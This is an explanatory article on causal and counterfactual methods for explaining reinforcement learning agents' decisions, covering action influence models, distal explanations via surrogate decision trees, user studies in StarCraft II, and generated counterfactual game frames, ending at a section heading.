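# Causal and counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning agents' decisions

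## The decision to be explained and the causal terms needed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. Its designers supply a numerical reward rather than the right actions, and training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. The trained agent is usually a neural network, and an engineer can't tell why it turned left by reading the network's parameters. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning look for such reasons. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they explain: a whole policy, a sequence of events, or one action in one situation.

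A causal explanation of an agent's decision states what produced the action or its outcome, and often what would have happened otherwise. Its terms come partly from reinforcement learning and partly from causal inference, the study of how to draw conclusions about cause and effect from data. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) write in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields developed with almost no contact.

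### Markov decision processes

Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state, and a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state. A state describes the situation, typically as a list of features such as position, speed or whether a door is open. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

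A policy is the rule, often a neural network, by which the agent turns a state into an action. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, while a stochastic one gives each action a probability. The agent aims for a large total reward over time. Many formulations discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

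The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the total reward expected after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. One common algorithm, Q-learning, estimates the action values of the best policy by correcting a running guess after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. When the estimates are good, the agent can take the action with the highest value. One answer to "why did it do that?" is then that the action had the highest Q-value. This is true but explains little, because a single number does not show which events it sums over or which feature of the state made it high.

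### A robot at a junction

A small example illustrates the terms. A warehouse robot carrying a parcel reaches a junction, where it can choose Short (a 2-step route) or Long (a 6-step route). Its reward is +10 for delivery, −1 for each step and −20 for a collision, with no discounting. Sometimes a worker stands in the short corridor. If the robot chooses Short while the worker is there, it collides with probability 0.5, but it still delivers the parcel. A warning light is on exactly when the worker is there.

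The action values at the junction follow by arithmetic:

| State | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Worker present, light on | 10 − 2 − 0.5 × 20 = −2 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| No worker, light off | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 6 = 4 |

The trained robot therefore goes Long only when the worker is present. Long is worth 4 in both rows. The worker's presence changes only the reward the robot would have received on the route it avoided, so an explanation that covers only the route it took would omit why the robot took it.

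### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables with one equation for each, stating how its value is fixed by its causes and by noise. Noise here means every influence from outside the model, and the model includes a probability distribution over it. All the chance sits in the noise: with the noise settled, the equations settle everything else. For the junction the equations are:

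- Worker := 1 if someone happens to be working in the corridor, otherwise 0 (this is noise)
- Light := Worker
- Route := the policy's output for Worker and Light (Long when both are 1, Short when both are 0)
- Collision := 1 if Worker = 1, Route = Short and a fair coin lands heads, otherwise 0 (the coin is noise too)
- Reward := 10 − steps on the route − 20 × Collision

The sign := marks a one-way dependence. A change on the right alters the left, and never the reverse.

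A Markov decision process is already close to a structural causal model. Hardt and Recht (2021) observe in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that a transition probability is effectively a structural equation, next state = f(state, action, noise), written without the noise term. Choosing good actions doesn't require that term, but working out what would have happened on a particular trip does.

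An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding what normally determines it. In the model, the chosen value replaces that variable's equation, and every other equation stays the same. Setting the warning light to on is written do(Light = 1). If an engineer switches the light on by hand, the equation "Light := Worker" no longer applies, and switching it on doesn't make a worker appear in the corridor. By contrast, an engineer who sees the light on in normal operation can be certain that the worker is there. An intervention can also replace a variable's equation with a new equation instead of a fixed value. For example, putting a new policy in charge of the robot replaces the equation for Route. Bareinboim and colleagues represent the deployment of a learning agent this way.

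### Association, intervention and counterfactual

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what an observer can infer about one thing from seeing another. Intervention concerns what will happen if somebody acts. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. In the driving examples of Bareinboim and colleagues, "Will braking hard avoid an accident?" is an interventional question, and "Did braking hard prevent the accident?" is a counterfactual one.

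At the junction, the question "what reward does going Short bring?" has a different answer on each level. For this calculation only, we assume that the worker is there on half of all trips.

- Association: in the trained robot's logs, trips by the short corridor earned 8 on average, because the robot goes that way only when the corridor is clear.
- Intervention: if a manager ordered the robot to go Short on every trip, half the trips would earn 8 and half would earn −2 on average, which makes 3.
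- Counterfactual: on a trip when the robot in fact went Long, the worker was there, so going Short would have earned −2 in expectation.

A manager who took the 8 from the logs as the payoff of an order to go Short would be far off, because the worker influences both the route and the reward. Statisticians call this confounding. It is easy to remove here because the worker is part of the state, so one can compare trips within each row of the table. When the common cause is missing from the state, the difference between the logged payoff and the payoff of an order remains. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a stock-keeping task in which unrecorded errors affect both the manager's orders and the day's profit. With an empty store and no order placed, the expected profit is 0.1 when the manager makes that choice and 0.82 when someone imposes it from outside. They conclude that the standard definition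 of a Markov decision process, with its single set of transition probabilities and rewards, describes only one level at a time.

Information from a lower level is not, in general, enough to answer a question at a higher one. Pearl argues that experiments cannot always answer counterfactual questions because no experimenter can go back to patients who took a drug and see how they would have fared without it. In *Sufficient Causes*, Pearl (2019) applies this point to reinforcement learning with a game in which a player wins a dollar by correctly guessing the toss of a fair coin and otherwise loses one. Experiments would show that "heads" and "tails" each win half the time, so neither guess has an advantage. Yet a player who has just won knows that the other guess would have lost.

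Action values belong to the level of intervention. Q(worker present, Short) = −2 is an average over many possible trips, each of which earns either 8 or −12.

### The three steps of a counterfactual

A structural causal model turns a counterfactual question into a calculation. Hardt and Recht treat the following procedure as the definition of a counterfactual:

1. Abduction: infer the noise from what happened, by discarding every setting of it that the observed events rule out and reweighting the rest.
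2. Action: change the variable in question, by intervention.
3. Prediction: recompute the outcome with the changed equation and the inferred noise.

On one trip early in training, when the robot still tried both routes, it took Short past the worker, did not collide and earned 8. Abduction shows that the coin landed tails. The action step sets Route to Long, and prediction gives a reward of 4, so Long would have been worse by 4. On another trip, the robot took Short, collided and earned −12. Long would again have earned 4, which is better by 16. The two differences average 6 in Long's favour, which is exactly the gap between the action values of Long and Short when the worker is present. The action values correctly describe the policy, but they do not show how the routes would have compared on either trip.

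The evidence often narrows down the possible values of the noise without determining them exactly. In Hardt and Recht's example, a commuter picks one of two routes at random. On bad days, which are half of all days, both routes are jammed. On good days, each route is clear unless it has had an accident, which happens with probability 1/2 on each. Before the commuter sets out, the chance that route 0 is clear is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. One morning the commuter takes route 1 and finds it jammed. Three equally likely combinations remain: a good day with an accident on route 1, a bad day with an accident on route 1, and a bad day without one. The chance of a good day is now 1/3, so the jam on route 1 lowers the chance that route 0 would have been clear to 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

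When the trained robot goes Long, the trip provides no evidence about how the coin would have landed, so the calculation gives equal chances of 8 and −12.

Writers on reinforcement learning do not always use "counterfactual" in this strict sense. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) reserves "hindsight" for queries that take the actual outcome into account and calls those that do not "what if" queries. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for models that generate video of traffic. Direct prediction uses only the history and the alternative action. Counterfactual prediction also uses what happened next to recover the state of that particular world, then estimates how the alternative manoeuvre would have turned out if the other road users had moved as they actually did. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain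 Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add small random shifts to a trained policy's actions and record the effect on total reward. They describe this as observing counterfactual outcomes, but on Pearl's levels it is intervention, because each shifted episode is a new run with new noise.

Questions about the choice itself are easier to answer than questions about its outcome, at least for a deterministic policy, because the choice does not depend on a random draw. Had the corridor been clear, the robot would have gone Short instead of Long. Setting Worker to 0 also turns the light off, and the policy outputs Short for that state.

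### Fact and foil

Even a complete causal model does not determine which causes an explanation should mention. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, draws on philosophy and psychology to argue that people who ask "why P?" usually mean "why P rather than Q?" without stating Q. The philosopher Peter Lipton called P the fact and Q the foil. For an agent, the fact is the action it took and the foil is the alternative the questioner has in mind.

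Whether an answer is good depends on the foil. Miller's survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), gives the example of Elizabeth, who opened a door because she was hot. That answers someone who expected her to leave the door closed, but not someone who wonders why she did not turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain turning it on equally well. Similarly, the answer to "Why did the robot choose Long rather than Short?" is the worker. The answer to "Why Long rather than no delivery at all?" is not the worker but the payment of 10, which exceeds the cost of six steps.

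Under Lipton's Difference Condition, a good answer must cite a cause of the fact, and that cause must have no counterpart in the history of the foil's not happening. Miller uses a program that classifies insects and spiders to show how this saves effort. To explain why the program labelled an image a bee rather than a fly, it is enough to mention the stinger and the four wings. The six legs are also a cause of the label "bee", but they can be left out because flies have six legs too.

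Some philosophers dispute that contrast is so basic. Dennis Temple held that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about a conjunction of two facts. Lipton replied that Temple's version demands a full account of P and another of not-Q, whereas people can answer the contrastive question without knowing most of the causes. The bee example supports Lipton, since someone who knows only the number of wings can say why it is a bee rather than a fly. Other philosophers maintain that some why-questions have no foil, and that a good answer to these traces an unbroken causal chain through time.

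Miller also distinguishes "rather than" questions from questions that compare two things that both happened. The answer to "Why did it go Long just now, when it went Short an hour ago?" is a difference between two real trips: the worker is there now but was not an hour ago. An engineer asks the same kind of question about why a retrained robot behaves differently from its predecessor in an identical situation, but in that case the difference is in the policy.

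### Five answers to one question

"Why did it go Long?" can still be a request for any of five things.

- The effects of the action. Going Long keeps the robot away from the worker, so it delivers the parcel without a collision. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, give this kind of answer by following a chain of causes from the action to the reward.
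- The feature of the state that mattered. The worker was in the corridor, and with the corridor clear the robot would have gone Short. Researchers who build counterfactual explanations, which Saulières defines by the part of the input that must change for the output to change, give this one.
- The comparison with Short. Long was worth 4 and Short −2, because Short carried an even chance of a collision. Van der Waa and colleagues (2018), whom Madumal and colleagues cite for contrastive explanations, answer in this way.
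- The cause of a later outcome. The parcel took six steps to arrive, and the questioner wants to know whether the choice at the junction was to blame. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl supply the answer with their definition of an actual cause, on which Miller builds his own account.
- The computation inside the network. Somewhere between the camera image and the motor command, certain activations, the numbers that the network's units compute, tipped the output towards Long. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study networks by measuring and altering those numbers, look for this answer.

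## Explaining an action by the chain of effects it starts

Some actions make sense only because of their later effects. In chess and Go, the usefulness of a move may become clear only much later in the game. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes reactive explanations, which refer only to the present moment, from proactive explanations, which include longer-term consequences. If a passenger asks why a self-driving car stopped, the reactive answer is that a pedestrian appeared. The proactive answer adds that the car would otherwise have hit the pedestrian. Madumal and colleagues generate proactive explanations by tracing a chain of causes from the agent's action to its reward.

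### The case for causes and goals

Madumal and colleagues draw on psychology to argue that people build causal models of the world and use them to decide what to do, make sense of new events and imagine how things could have gone otherwise. An explanation in the form of a causal chain should therefore be easier to understand than a list of features.

The chain should also end in a goal. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* describes a study in which people judged explanations for "Fred went to the restaurant". They rated "Fred was hungry", which points to a goal, above "Fred had money in his pocket", which is only a precondition. They rated the two together higher still. In later experiments, people preferred the goal alone for ordinary actions. Preconditions matter more when something has blocked the action, as when Fred wants a coffee but can't pay for it.

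People also leave out most causes when they explain an event. One short story used in psychology experiments describes a fatal car accident with over 20 events and 30 causes, but people explain the accident with only a few of them. People also find statistics unsatisfying without an underlying cause. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam learns little from hearing that most students got about 50%.

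All this evidence concerns what people accept as a good explanation. Miller's survey treats truth as a separate requirement that is not enough on its own. A method built around human preferences therefore still needs evidence that it cites the right causes.

### The action influence model

An action influence model is a structural causal model of the task in which every causal link is labeled with the action that activates it. A variable can have several equations, one for each action (strictly, each set of actions) that influences it, whereas in an ordinary structural causal model it has only one. The variables with no outgoing links are the reward variables.

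Madumal and colleagues use StarCraft II as their main example. In this strategy game, players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other. The researchers gave their agent a simplified version with four actions and nine state variables. The main part of the model looks like this:

| Action | Equations it activates |
|---|---|
| Build supply depot | supply depots := f₁(workers) |
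| Build barracks | barracks := f₂(workers) |
| Train marine | own units := f₃(supply depots, barracks) |
| Attack | destroyed units := f₄(own units); destroyed buildings := f₅(own units) |

Supply depots let a player support a larger army, and barracks produce marines. The number of depots affects the number of units only when the agent trains a marine, so the link between the two is labeled "train marine".

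In the smaller example of the warehouse robot at its junction, the link from Worker to Collision is labeled Short because the worker can cause a collision only if the robot takes the short corridor. The link is inactive when the robot goes Long.

To explain an action at a particular moment, Madumal and colleagues set every state variable to its observed value. They call this the actual instantiation. The model then no longer has to compute the present state, so the noise terms are irrelevant to it.

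### Answering "why?"

A complete explanation of an action is the whole causal chain from the action to every reward it can lead to, with the current value of each variable along the way. A program finds the chain by depth-first search, following one path to its end before trying the next. For "build supply depot", the chain runs from supply depots to the agent's own units, then to destroyed units and destroyed buildings.

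In a large graph such a chain would overwhelm the listener. Madumal and colleagues therefore define a minimally complete explanation, which keeps only the first and last links. It contains three things:

- the variable that the action changes directly, which is the immediate reason for the action
- the variables just before the reward
- the reward variables themselves

The explanation includes the variables just before the reward because a reward is only a number, and people need to know what produces it. The StarCraft chain is so short that the explanation omits nothing. Suppose, for a longer chain, that a robot charges its battery, which raises its battery level, then its range, then the number of aisles it can visit, then the parcels it collects and then the parcels it delivers. The minimally complete explanation would keep the battery level, the parcels collected and the parcels delivered,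 and would omit the range and the aisles.

A better rule for shortening the chain might keep whatever the listener does not already know, but Madumal and colleagues assume that they know nothing about the listener.

This kind of "why" answer covers only the chain of effects from the action the agent took, so for the robot at the junction it would leave out the worker. The explanation would include the worker only if somebody asked "Why not Short?"

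### "Why not build barracks?"

For "why not" questions, Madumal and colleagues define a minimally complete contrastive explanation. Their program takes three steps:

1. Find the minimally complete explanation of the actual action, using the current values.
2. Find the minimally complete explanation of the alternative action, using values under which the model would favour that alternative. They call these values the counterfactual instantiation.
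3. Keep the variables whose values differ between the two, following Lipton's Difference Condition, and add the reward variables of the actual action.

In their worked case, the agent has just built a supply depot, and a viewer asks why it did not build barracks instead.

| Variable | Actual value | Counterfactual value |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 12 |
| Supply depots | 1 | 3 |
| Barracks | 2 | 2 |
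| Own units | 22 | 22 |
| Destroyed units | 10 | 10 |
| Destroyed buildings | 7 | 7 |

Only the number of supply depots differs, 1 against 3. A sentence template turns this contrast into an answer that leaves out the numbers: building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more supply depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

The 3 is the number of depots that is best under the model at that moment. With 3 depots, the agent would no longer be short of them, and building barracks would make sense. The number is not an effect of building barracks, which in the graph leads to more units and more destruction but never to more depots. The formal definition recomputes only the effects of the alternative action, so it produces this number only if one also applies the equation for depots.

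This use of "counterfactual" is looser than the three-step calculation of abduction, action and prediction. That calculation would take this particular game, replace the depot with barracks and work out how the game would have continued. Madumal and colleagues instead compare the actual state with one in which barracks would have been the better choice.

### Fitting the equations to a hand-drawn graph

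The designer draws the graph by hand, and a program fits the equations by regression. While the agent trains, the program stores each step as a record of the state, action, reward and next state. It then uses random batches of these records to adjust the equations. Each record affects only the equations for its action. For example, a step on which the agent built a supply depot adjusts f₁ but not the other four equations.

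Any regression method can be used. Madumal and colleagues tried linear regression, decision trees and small neural networks, and found linear regression adequate in most tasks. They wanted only an approximation of the game's dynamics that was good enough for explanations, and did not attempt the hard problem of learning the full dynamics.

The person who draws the graph decides which way the links point, because regression does not determine their direction. If workers and depots both increase over a game, an equation that predicts workers from depots may fit as well as one that predicts depots from workers. Madumal and colleagues consider the graph much easier to specify by hand than the equations, and add that a designer can test it against data. They also call the need for a ready-made graph a weakness of the method.

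Nashed and Goldman (2022) object in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that the method also assumes discrete actions and a graph with end points where the chains can stop. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) learn their graphs from data and find that action labels work badly in games where a player commands many units. If a unit can only attack, its link to the enemy's base will always be labelled "attack" while it is destroying that base, which a viewer can already see on the screen. When many units act at once, a change in the game may also not correspond to any single action.

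### Predicting the agent's next action

Madumal and colleagues tested the fitted models by using them to predict each agent's next action. For every equation, the program compares the variable's predicted value with its actual value. It then picks the equation with the largest gap and predicts the action attached to it. If the equation for depots gives 3 and the agent has 1, the gap is 2, and the program predicts "build supply depot" unless some other gap is larger. This assumes that a good agent will correct the largest shortfall first. The researchers call the method an approximation, and it is rough because it compares a gap in depots directly with a gap in enemy units.

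With linear regression, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II and 83.8% in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In three other standard test tasks, accuracy was between 68% and 70%. In BipedalWalker, where the agent controls a two-legged robot, it was only about 57% with every regression method, because the actions are continuous quantities rather than a short list of options and the model cannot handle them accurately.

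These predictions do not use the agent's policy, so they succeed to the extent that the agent does what the task calls for. They would score badly for an agent with odd habits, even if the model of the game were perfect.

### The study with 120 people

Madumal and colleagues then tested whether the explanations help people. They recruited 120 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and split them evenly into four groups. One group received causal explanations from the action influence model, and another received a version with finer-grained actions in the graph. A third group received "relevant variable" explanations from an earlier method, which only mention a variable that the action is likely to increase. The last group watched the game without explanations.

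Participants first watched five 15-second clips of the agent playing. After each clip, those in the explanation groups could ask "why" and "why not" questions about its actions and received a written answer with a diagram. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. Half of these clips showed behaviour that participants could explain with a causal chain they had already seen, and the other half required them to combine chains. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0.

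| Explanations | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The causal group scored 2.40 points more than the group without explanations (p = 0.006) and 1.97 more than the relevant-variable group (p = 0.034). The detailed-version group's score did not differ significantly from any other group's.

A participant who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8, only slightly below the average for the group without explanations. When the researchers gave no points for "I don't know", the averages hardly changed, which means few people had chosen it. Under that scoring, the causal group predicted about 5.5 of the 8 actions correctly, compared with 4.2 for the group without explanations.

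Participants also rated the causal explanations as more complete, more sufficient in detail and more satisfying than the relevant-variable ones. Their ratings of how well they understood the agent did not differ significantly, and the explanations had no significant effect on trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need longer interaction to develop, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player.

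The study is good evidence that causal chains help people predict this agent. But it doesn't show whether participants learned how the agent decides, or learned how StarCraft works and then predicted what any sensible player would do.

### Opportunity chains

In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the same group next studied how people explain an agent's behaviour in their own words. They showed 30 people a StarCraft II agent, with causal explanations, simpler explanations or none, and asked each person to write eight explanations of new behaviour. They tagged the concepts in the 240 texts.

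The participants mentioned the agent's actions and the features of the game most often, followed by time, especially actions that the agent would take later. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could then train soldiers. Even people who had received no explanations used causal language. However, participants may have mentioned future actions often partly because each had to predict the agent's next action just before writing.

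Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, a storm leaves water on a road, which allows ice to form, and a driver slips on the ice and crashes. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* reviews experiments that support mentioning both A and B when explaining C. When A and B are of the same type, such as two natural events, people have little preference for the more recent one and regard both as necessary.

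An agent's distal action is the future action that depends most on the one it is taking now. In psychology, by contrast, a "distal" cause lies far in the past. In StarCraft II, the agent cannot train marines until it has built barracks, so training marines is a distal action for "build barracks". An explanation based only on present conditions would miss that the agent builds barracks in order to train marines.

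### A decision tree in place of the policy

The distal model also changes where the reasons come from. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that the equations of the action influence model describe the environment and not the policy. An explanation from that model can therefore justify an action without identifying what led the agent to take it.

Their remedy is a surrogate policy, a simpler model trained to imitate the agent and examined in its place. They use a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on features of the state. They train the tree on the states the agent meets and the actions it takes during its own training. To keep explanations short, they allow the tree only as many end points as there are actions. If the agent's policy is already a decision tree, no surrogate is needed.

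To answer a "why" question, the program collects the features the tree tested on the path to the chosen action and keeps only those that also lie on the action's causal chain in the hand-drawn graph. In one StarCraft case, the tree chose "build supply depot" after testing the number of own units, which was 4, and the number of barracks, which was 1. The causal chain for depots contains own units but not barracks, so the explanation omits the barracks and mentions the 4 units and the goal of destroying units and buildings.

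The researchers use this filter to remove variables that are causally irrelevant to the action within the game. However, the tree used the number of barracks to select the action, and the agent may have used it too. If an agent had learned to rely on a feature unrelated to the task, the filter would remove that feature from the explanation, although an engineer looking for faults would most want to see it.

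The procedure for answering "why not" questions is also new. The program changes the tested features one at a time, starting with the test nearest the end of the path, and moves each value just past its threshold until the tree outputs the other action. In the researchers' example, the agent had 3 barracks and built a supply depot. The tree's threshold was 2, and with 1.99 barracks the tree would have output "build barracks" instead. No game can contain 1.99 barracks, but contrasting 3 with 1.99 still shows that the agent already had more than the threshold number.

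The researchers measured how often the tree's action matched the agent's. The table below compares this rate with the best result from the three regression methods using the earlier equations.

| Task | Equations, best method | Small tree | Tree without size limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% | 86.2% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
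| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% | 86.0% |

The small tree did better than the equations in all six tasks, though by less than one percentage point in LunarLander. This is not surprising, since the researchers fitted the tree to the agent's choices and the equations to the behaviour of the environment. Removing the tree's size limit helped little and made the result much worse in StarCraft II.

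### Predicting the action that comes next

To find the distal action, the researchers train a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences. It receives a series of past states and actions and outputs the distal action with its expected total reward. They train it to predict the next action on the relevant causal chain. The program includes the predicted action in the explanation only if it lies on the causal chain of the current action.

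When an agent trains a marine instead of building barracks, the earlier model's explanation is that a marine adds to the agent's units and that the goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings. The more specific distal explanation is that the agent has fewer than 18 units, the best number, so it trains a marine to enable an attack, with the same goal.

The network learns which action tends to come next, but not whether the current action makes it possible. An agent might usually attack after training a marine even if it could have attacked without one. The claim that one action enables another rests on the causal graph, which the researchers drew by hand for all their tasks. They acknowledge that this may become infeasible in larger domains.

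### The study with 90 people

A second study compared the distal explanations with the earlier causal ones and with no explanations. Each of the 90 participants saw three scenarios built with StarCraft II, with a different type of explanation in each, so 30 people saw each combination of scenario and explanation type. In the adversarial scenario, the agent builds a base and attacks an enemy. In the rescue scenario, it finds a missing unit and brings it home. In both, participants predicted the agent's next action four times.

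In the collaborative scenario, the agent and the participant controlled separate parts of the map and had to build a series of structures together. The question was "What would you do next?", and the right answer was the action that best supported the agent.

| Scenario | None | Causal | Distal | p, distal against causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38% | 53% | 60% | 0.297 |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% | 0.095 |
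| Collaborative | 46% | 50% | 81% | below 0.001 |

(For causal explanations in the adversarial scenario, the researchers give 53% in one place and 50% in another. Their test statistic fits 53%.)

Distal explanations did better than no explanations in all three scenarios, but they did clearly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative task. In that task, participants gave distal explanations the top mark about 40% of the time on all four measures of quality, compared with about 20% for causal explanations. In the other two scenarios, the only significant difference in ratings was that participants in the adversarial scenario rated distal explanations higher for sufficient detail.

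The researchers leave open why the advantage was so concentrated. One likely reason is that a partner who has to support the agent needs to know what it is about to do, and a distal explanation includes that information.

The results are less favourable to the original action influence model than the first study's. Its explanations were significantly better than no explanations only in the adversarial scenario (p = 0.019), which most resembles the game in the first study. Even there, the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.056) in a test that compared participants' scores instead of pooling all their answers.

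### Agreement for different reasons

The researchers treat the tree's accuracy as a measure of how faithful it is to the agent's policy. Cynthia Rudin disputes this kind of inference in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), because a model can perform almost identically to the original and still use completely different features. Her example is software that predicts whether a person will be arrested again. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data she studied, so a surrogate could imitate the software fairly accurately with a rule about race, even if the software used only age and criminal history.

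This is a practical concern because the trees are small. CartPole has two actions, so its tree has two end points and only one test, on one feature. That test reproduces the agent's choice 96.8% of the time. The agent's network receives four features, and its choice may depend on all of them, but an explanation from this tree can include only one.

A tree that imitates an agent more closely does not necessarily give the right reason for its action. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) also replaces an agent with a decision tree, but collects training data from states that the tree reaches as well as from those that the agent reaches. This prevents small errors from accumulating when the tree is in control. But at the warehouse junction, the warning light is on exactly when the worker is present, whether the agent or the tree is in control. A tree that tests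 the light and a tree that tests for the worker would both match the robot on every trip, but the first would give the light as the reason for going Long and the second would give the worker. To find out whether the light alone is enough to make the robot go Long, an engineer would have to switch it on by hand while the corridor is empty and see which way the robot goes.

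## Explaining an action by the smallest change that would alter it

Switching a warning light on by hand tests one feature of one situation. A program can run many such tests on a policy to search for a counterfactual state, which is close to the actual state but would lead the agent to choose a different action. This search needs no hand-drawn graph of the task and no surrogate policy.

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the Atari game Ms. Pacman, in which the player collects pills in a maze and avoids ghosts. The agent does not take the fastest path to a pill. It may be avoiding a ghost, or it may have failed to recognise the path. In the counterfactual state, the ghost is gone and the agent takes the fastest path, which suggests the ghost was the reason.

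Few researchers have built explanations of this kind for reinforcement learning agents. Of the 54 works on explaining single actions that Saulières reviews, only five use counterfactual states.

### The nearest state with another action

Let π be the policy, s the actual state and d a measure of the distance between two states. The program looks for the state s′ that solves this problem:

minimise d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) ≠ π(s)

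If the questioner has a particular alternative a′ in mind, the condition becomes π(s′) = a′.

Suppose the warehouse robot has gone Long with Worker and Light both 1, and distance is the number of features changed. If the policy relies only on the light, switching the light off makes the robot go Short, so the nearest counterfactual state is at distance 1. If the policy relies only on the worker, removing the worker has the same effect. If the robot goes Short only when both features are 0, the nearest counterfactual state is at distance 2. These three policies produce identical logs, but the search returns a different result for each. The search must run the policy on states that never occur in the warehouse, and researchers disagree about whether explanations should use such states.

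Agents that play from images are harder to explain because the nearest image that changes the action often differs from the original frame only in slight ways that mean nothing to a person. *SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) notes that direct optimisation works well on short lists of features but produces incongruous or adversarial examples on images. Attackers look for such images on purpose, and *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how easily minor manipulations of an image can mislead an agent. An adversarial image satisfies the formula above, but it can't show a viewer whether the agent was avoiding a ghost. Researchers therefore train a generator, a neural network that outputs images resembling real frames, so that a person can recognise the counterfactual state.

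### Taking the action out and putting another one in

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, built the first such generator for agents that play from images. They divide the agent's network in two. The early layers turn a frame s into a latent vector z, a list of activations that summarises the frame, and the last layer turns z into a probability for each action. They then train three further components on frames from the agent's own play:

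- An encoder E compresses the frame into a code E(s). A second network, the discriminator, tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from this code, and the encoder learns to make the discriminator as uncertain as possible. The code should end up describing everything in the frame except what bears on the action.
- A generator G receives the code and the agent's action probabilities and learns to redraw the original frame. Because the code lacks the information related to the action, the generator has to work out from the probabilities how to draw those parts of the frame.
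- A Wasserstein autoencoder learns to compress z into a smaller vector w and to recover z from it. This provides a smoothed copy of the agent's latent space, in which a small step from a realistic point should lead to another realistic point.

To explain an action, the program computes w for the actual frame. It then moves w by gradient descent, a long series of small corrections, to a nearby point w* whose recovered latent vector z* makes the agent favour the other action a′. In symbols, it minimises ‖w* − w‖² subject to a′ having the highest probability. Finally, the generator draws the counterfactual state from the old code and the new probabilities:

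s′ = G(E(s), π(z*))

Olson and colleagues use a search instead of the simpler method of giving the generator a probability of 1 for a′. They argue that the agent would not really output an arbitrary set of probabilities, and that using one would lead to unrealistic images.

The weak point is the last step, generating an image from z*. The search ensures that z* leads to a′, but the agent never computes z* from an image. When the generated image passes through the agent's early layers, they may produce a quite different latent vector, leading to an action other than a′. The generator's training doesn't directly penalise this.

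### Realism and the hidden ship

Olson and colleagues asked people to rate the realism of images on a scale up to 6. Real frames averaged 4.97 and frames from the full method averaged 4.00, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.458). Removing some of the method's components lowered the average to 1.93.

The study does not show that the generated frames look as real as the real ones. The p-value means that, if there were no true difference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance in about 46% of such studies. There may be a true difference that the study was too small or too noisy to detect. To demonstrate equivalence, researchers choose in advance the largest difference they would regard as negligible, such as half a point, and then show that the true difference is very likely smaller. The difference here was 0.97 points, so the study could not have passed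 that test with a half-point limit.

The second study used two agents that play Space Invaders, in which the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at invaders above. One agent was normal, and the other was flawed because it couldn't see its own ship. Participants watched both agents play, said which one they thought was flawed, looked at explanations and answered again. One group saw generated counterfactual states, and for comparison another group saw the nearest real frames in which the agent had chosen a different action.

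| Explanations | Found the flawed agent before | Found it after | Named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated states | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest real frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns, so neither group could reliably tell the agents apart by watching them. A second chance to answer doesn't explain the improvement, since the group with real frames had one too and did worse.

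In the states generated for the flawed agent, the ship never moved, although other objects changed. A viewer who notices this can infer that the ship has no effect on the agent's choices. Real frames are much less likely to reveal this, because two moments in a game usually differ in many ways, including the ship's position.

### Each action as an image domain

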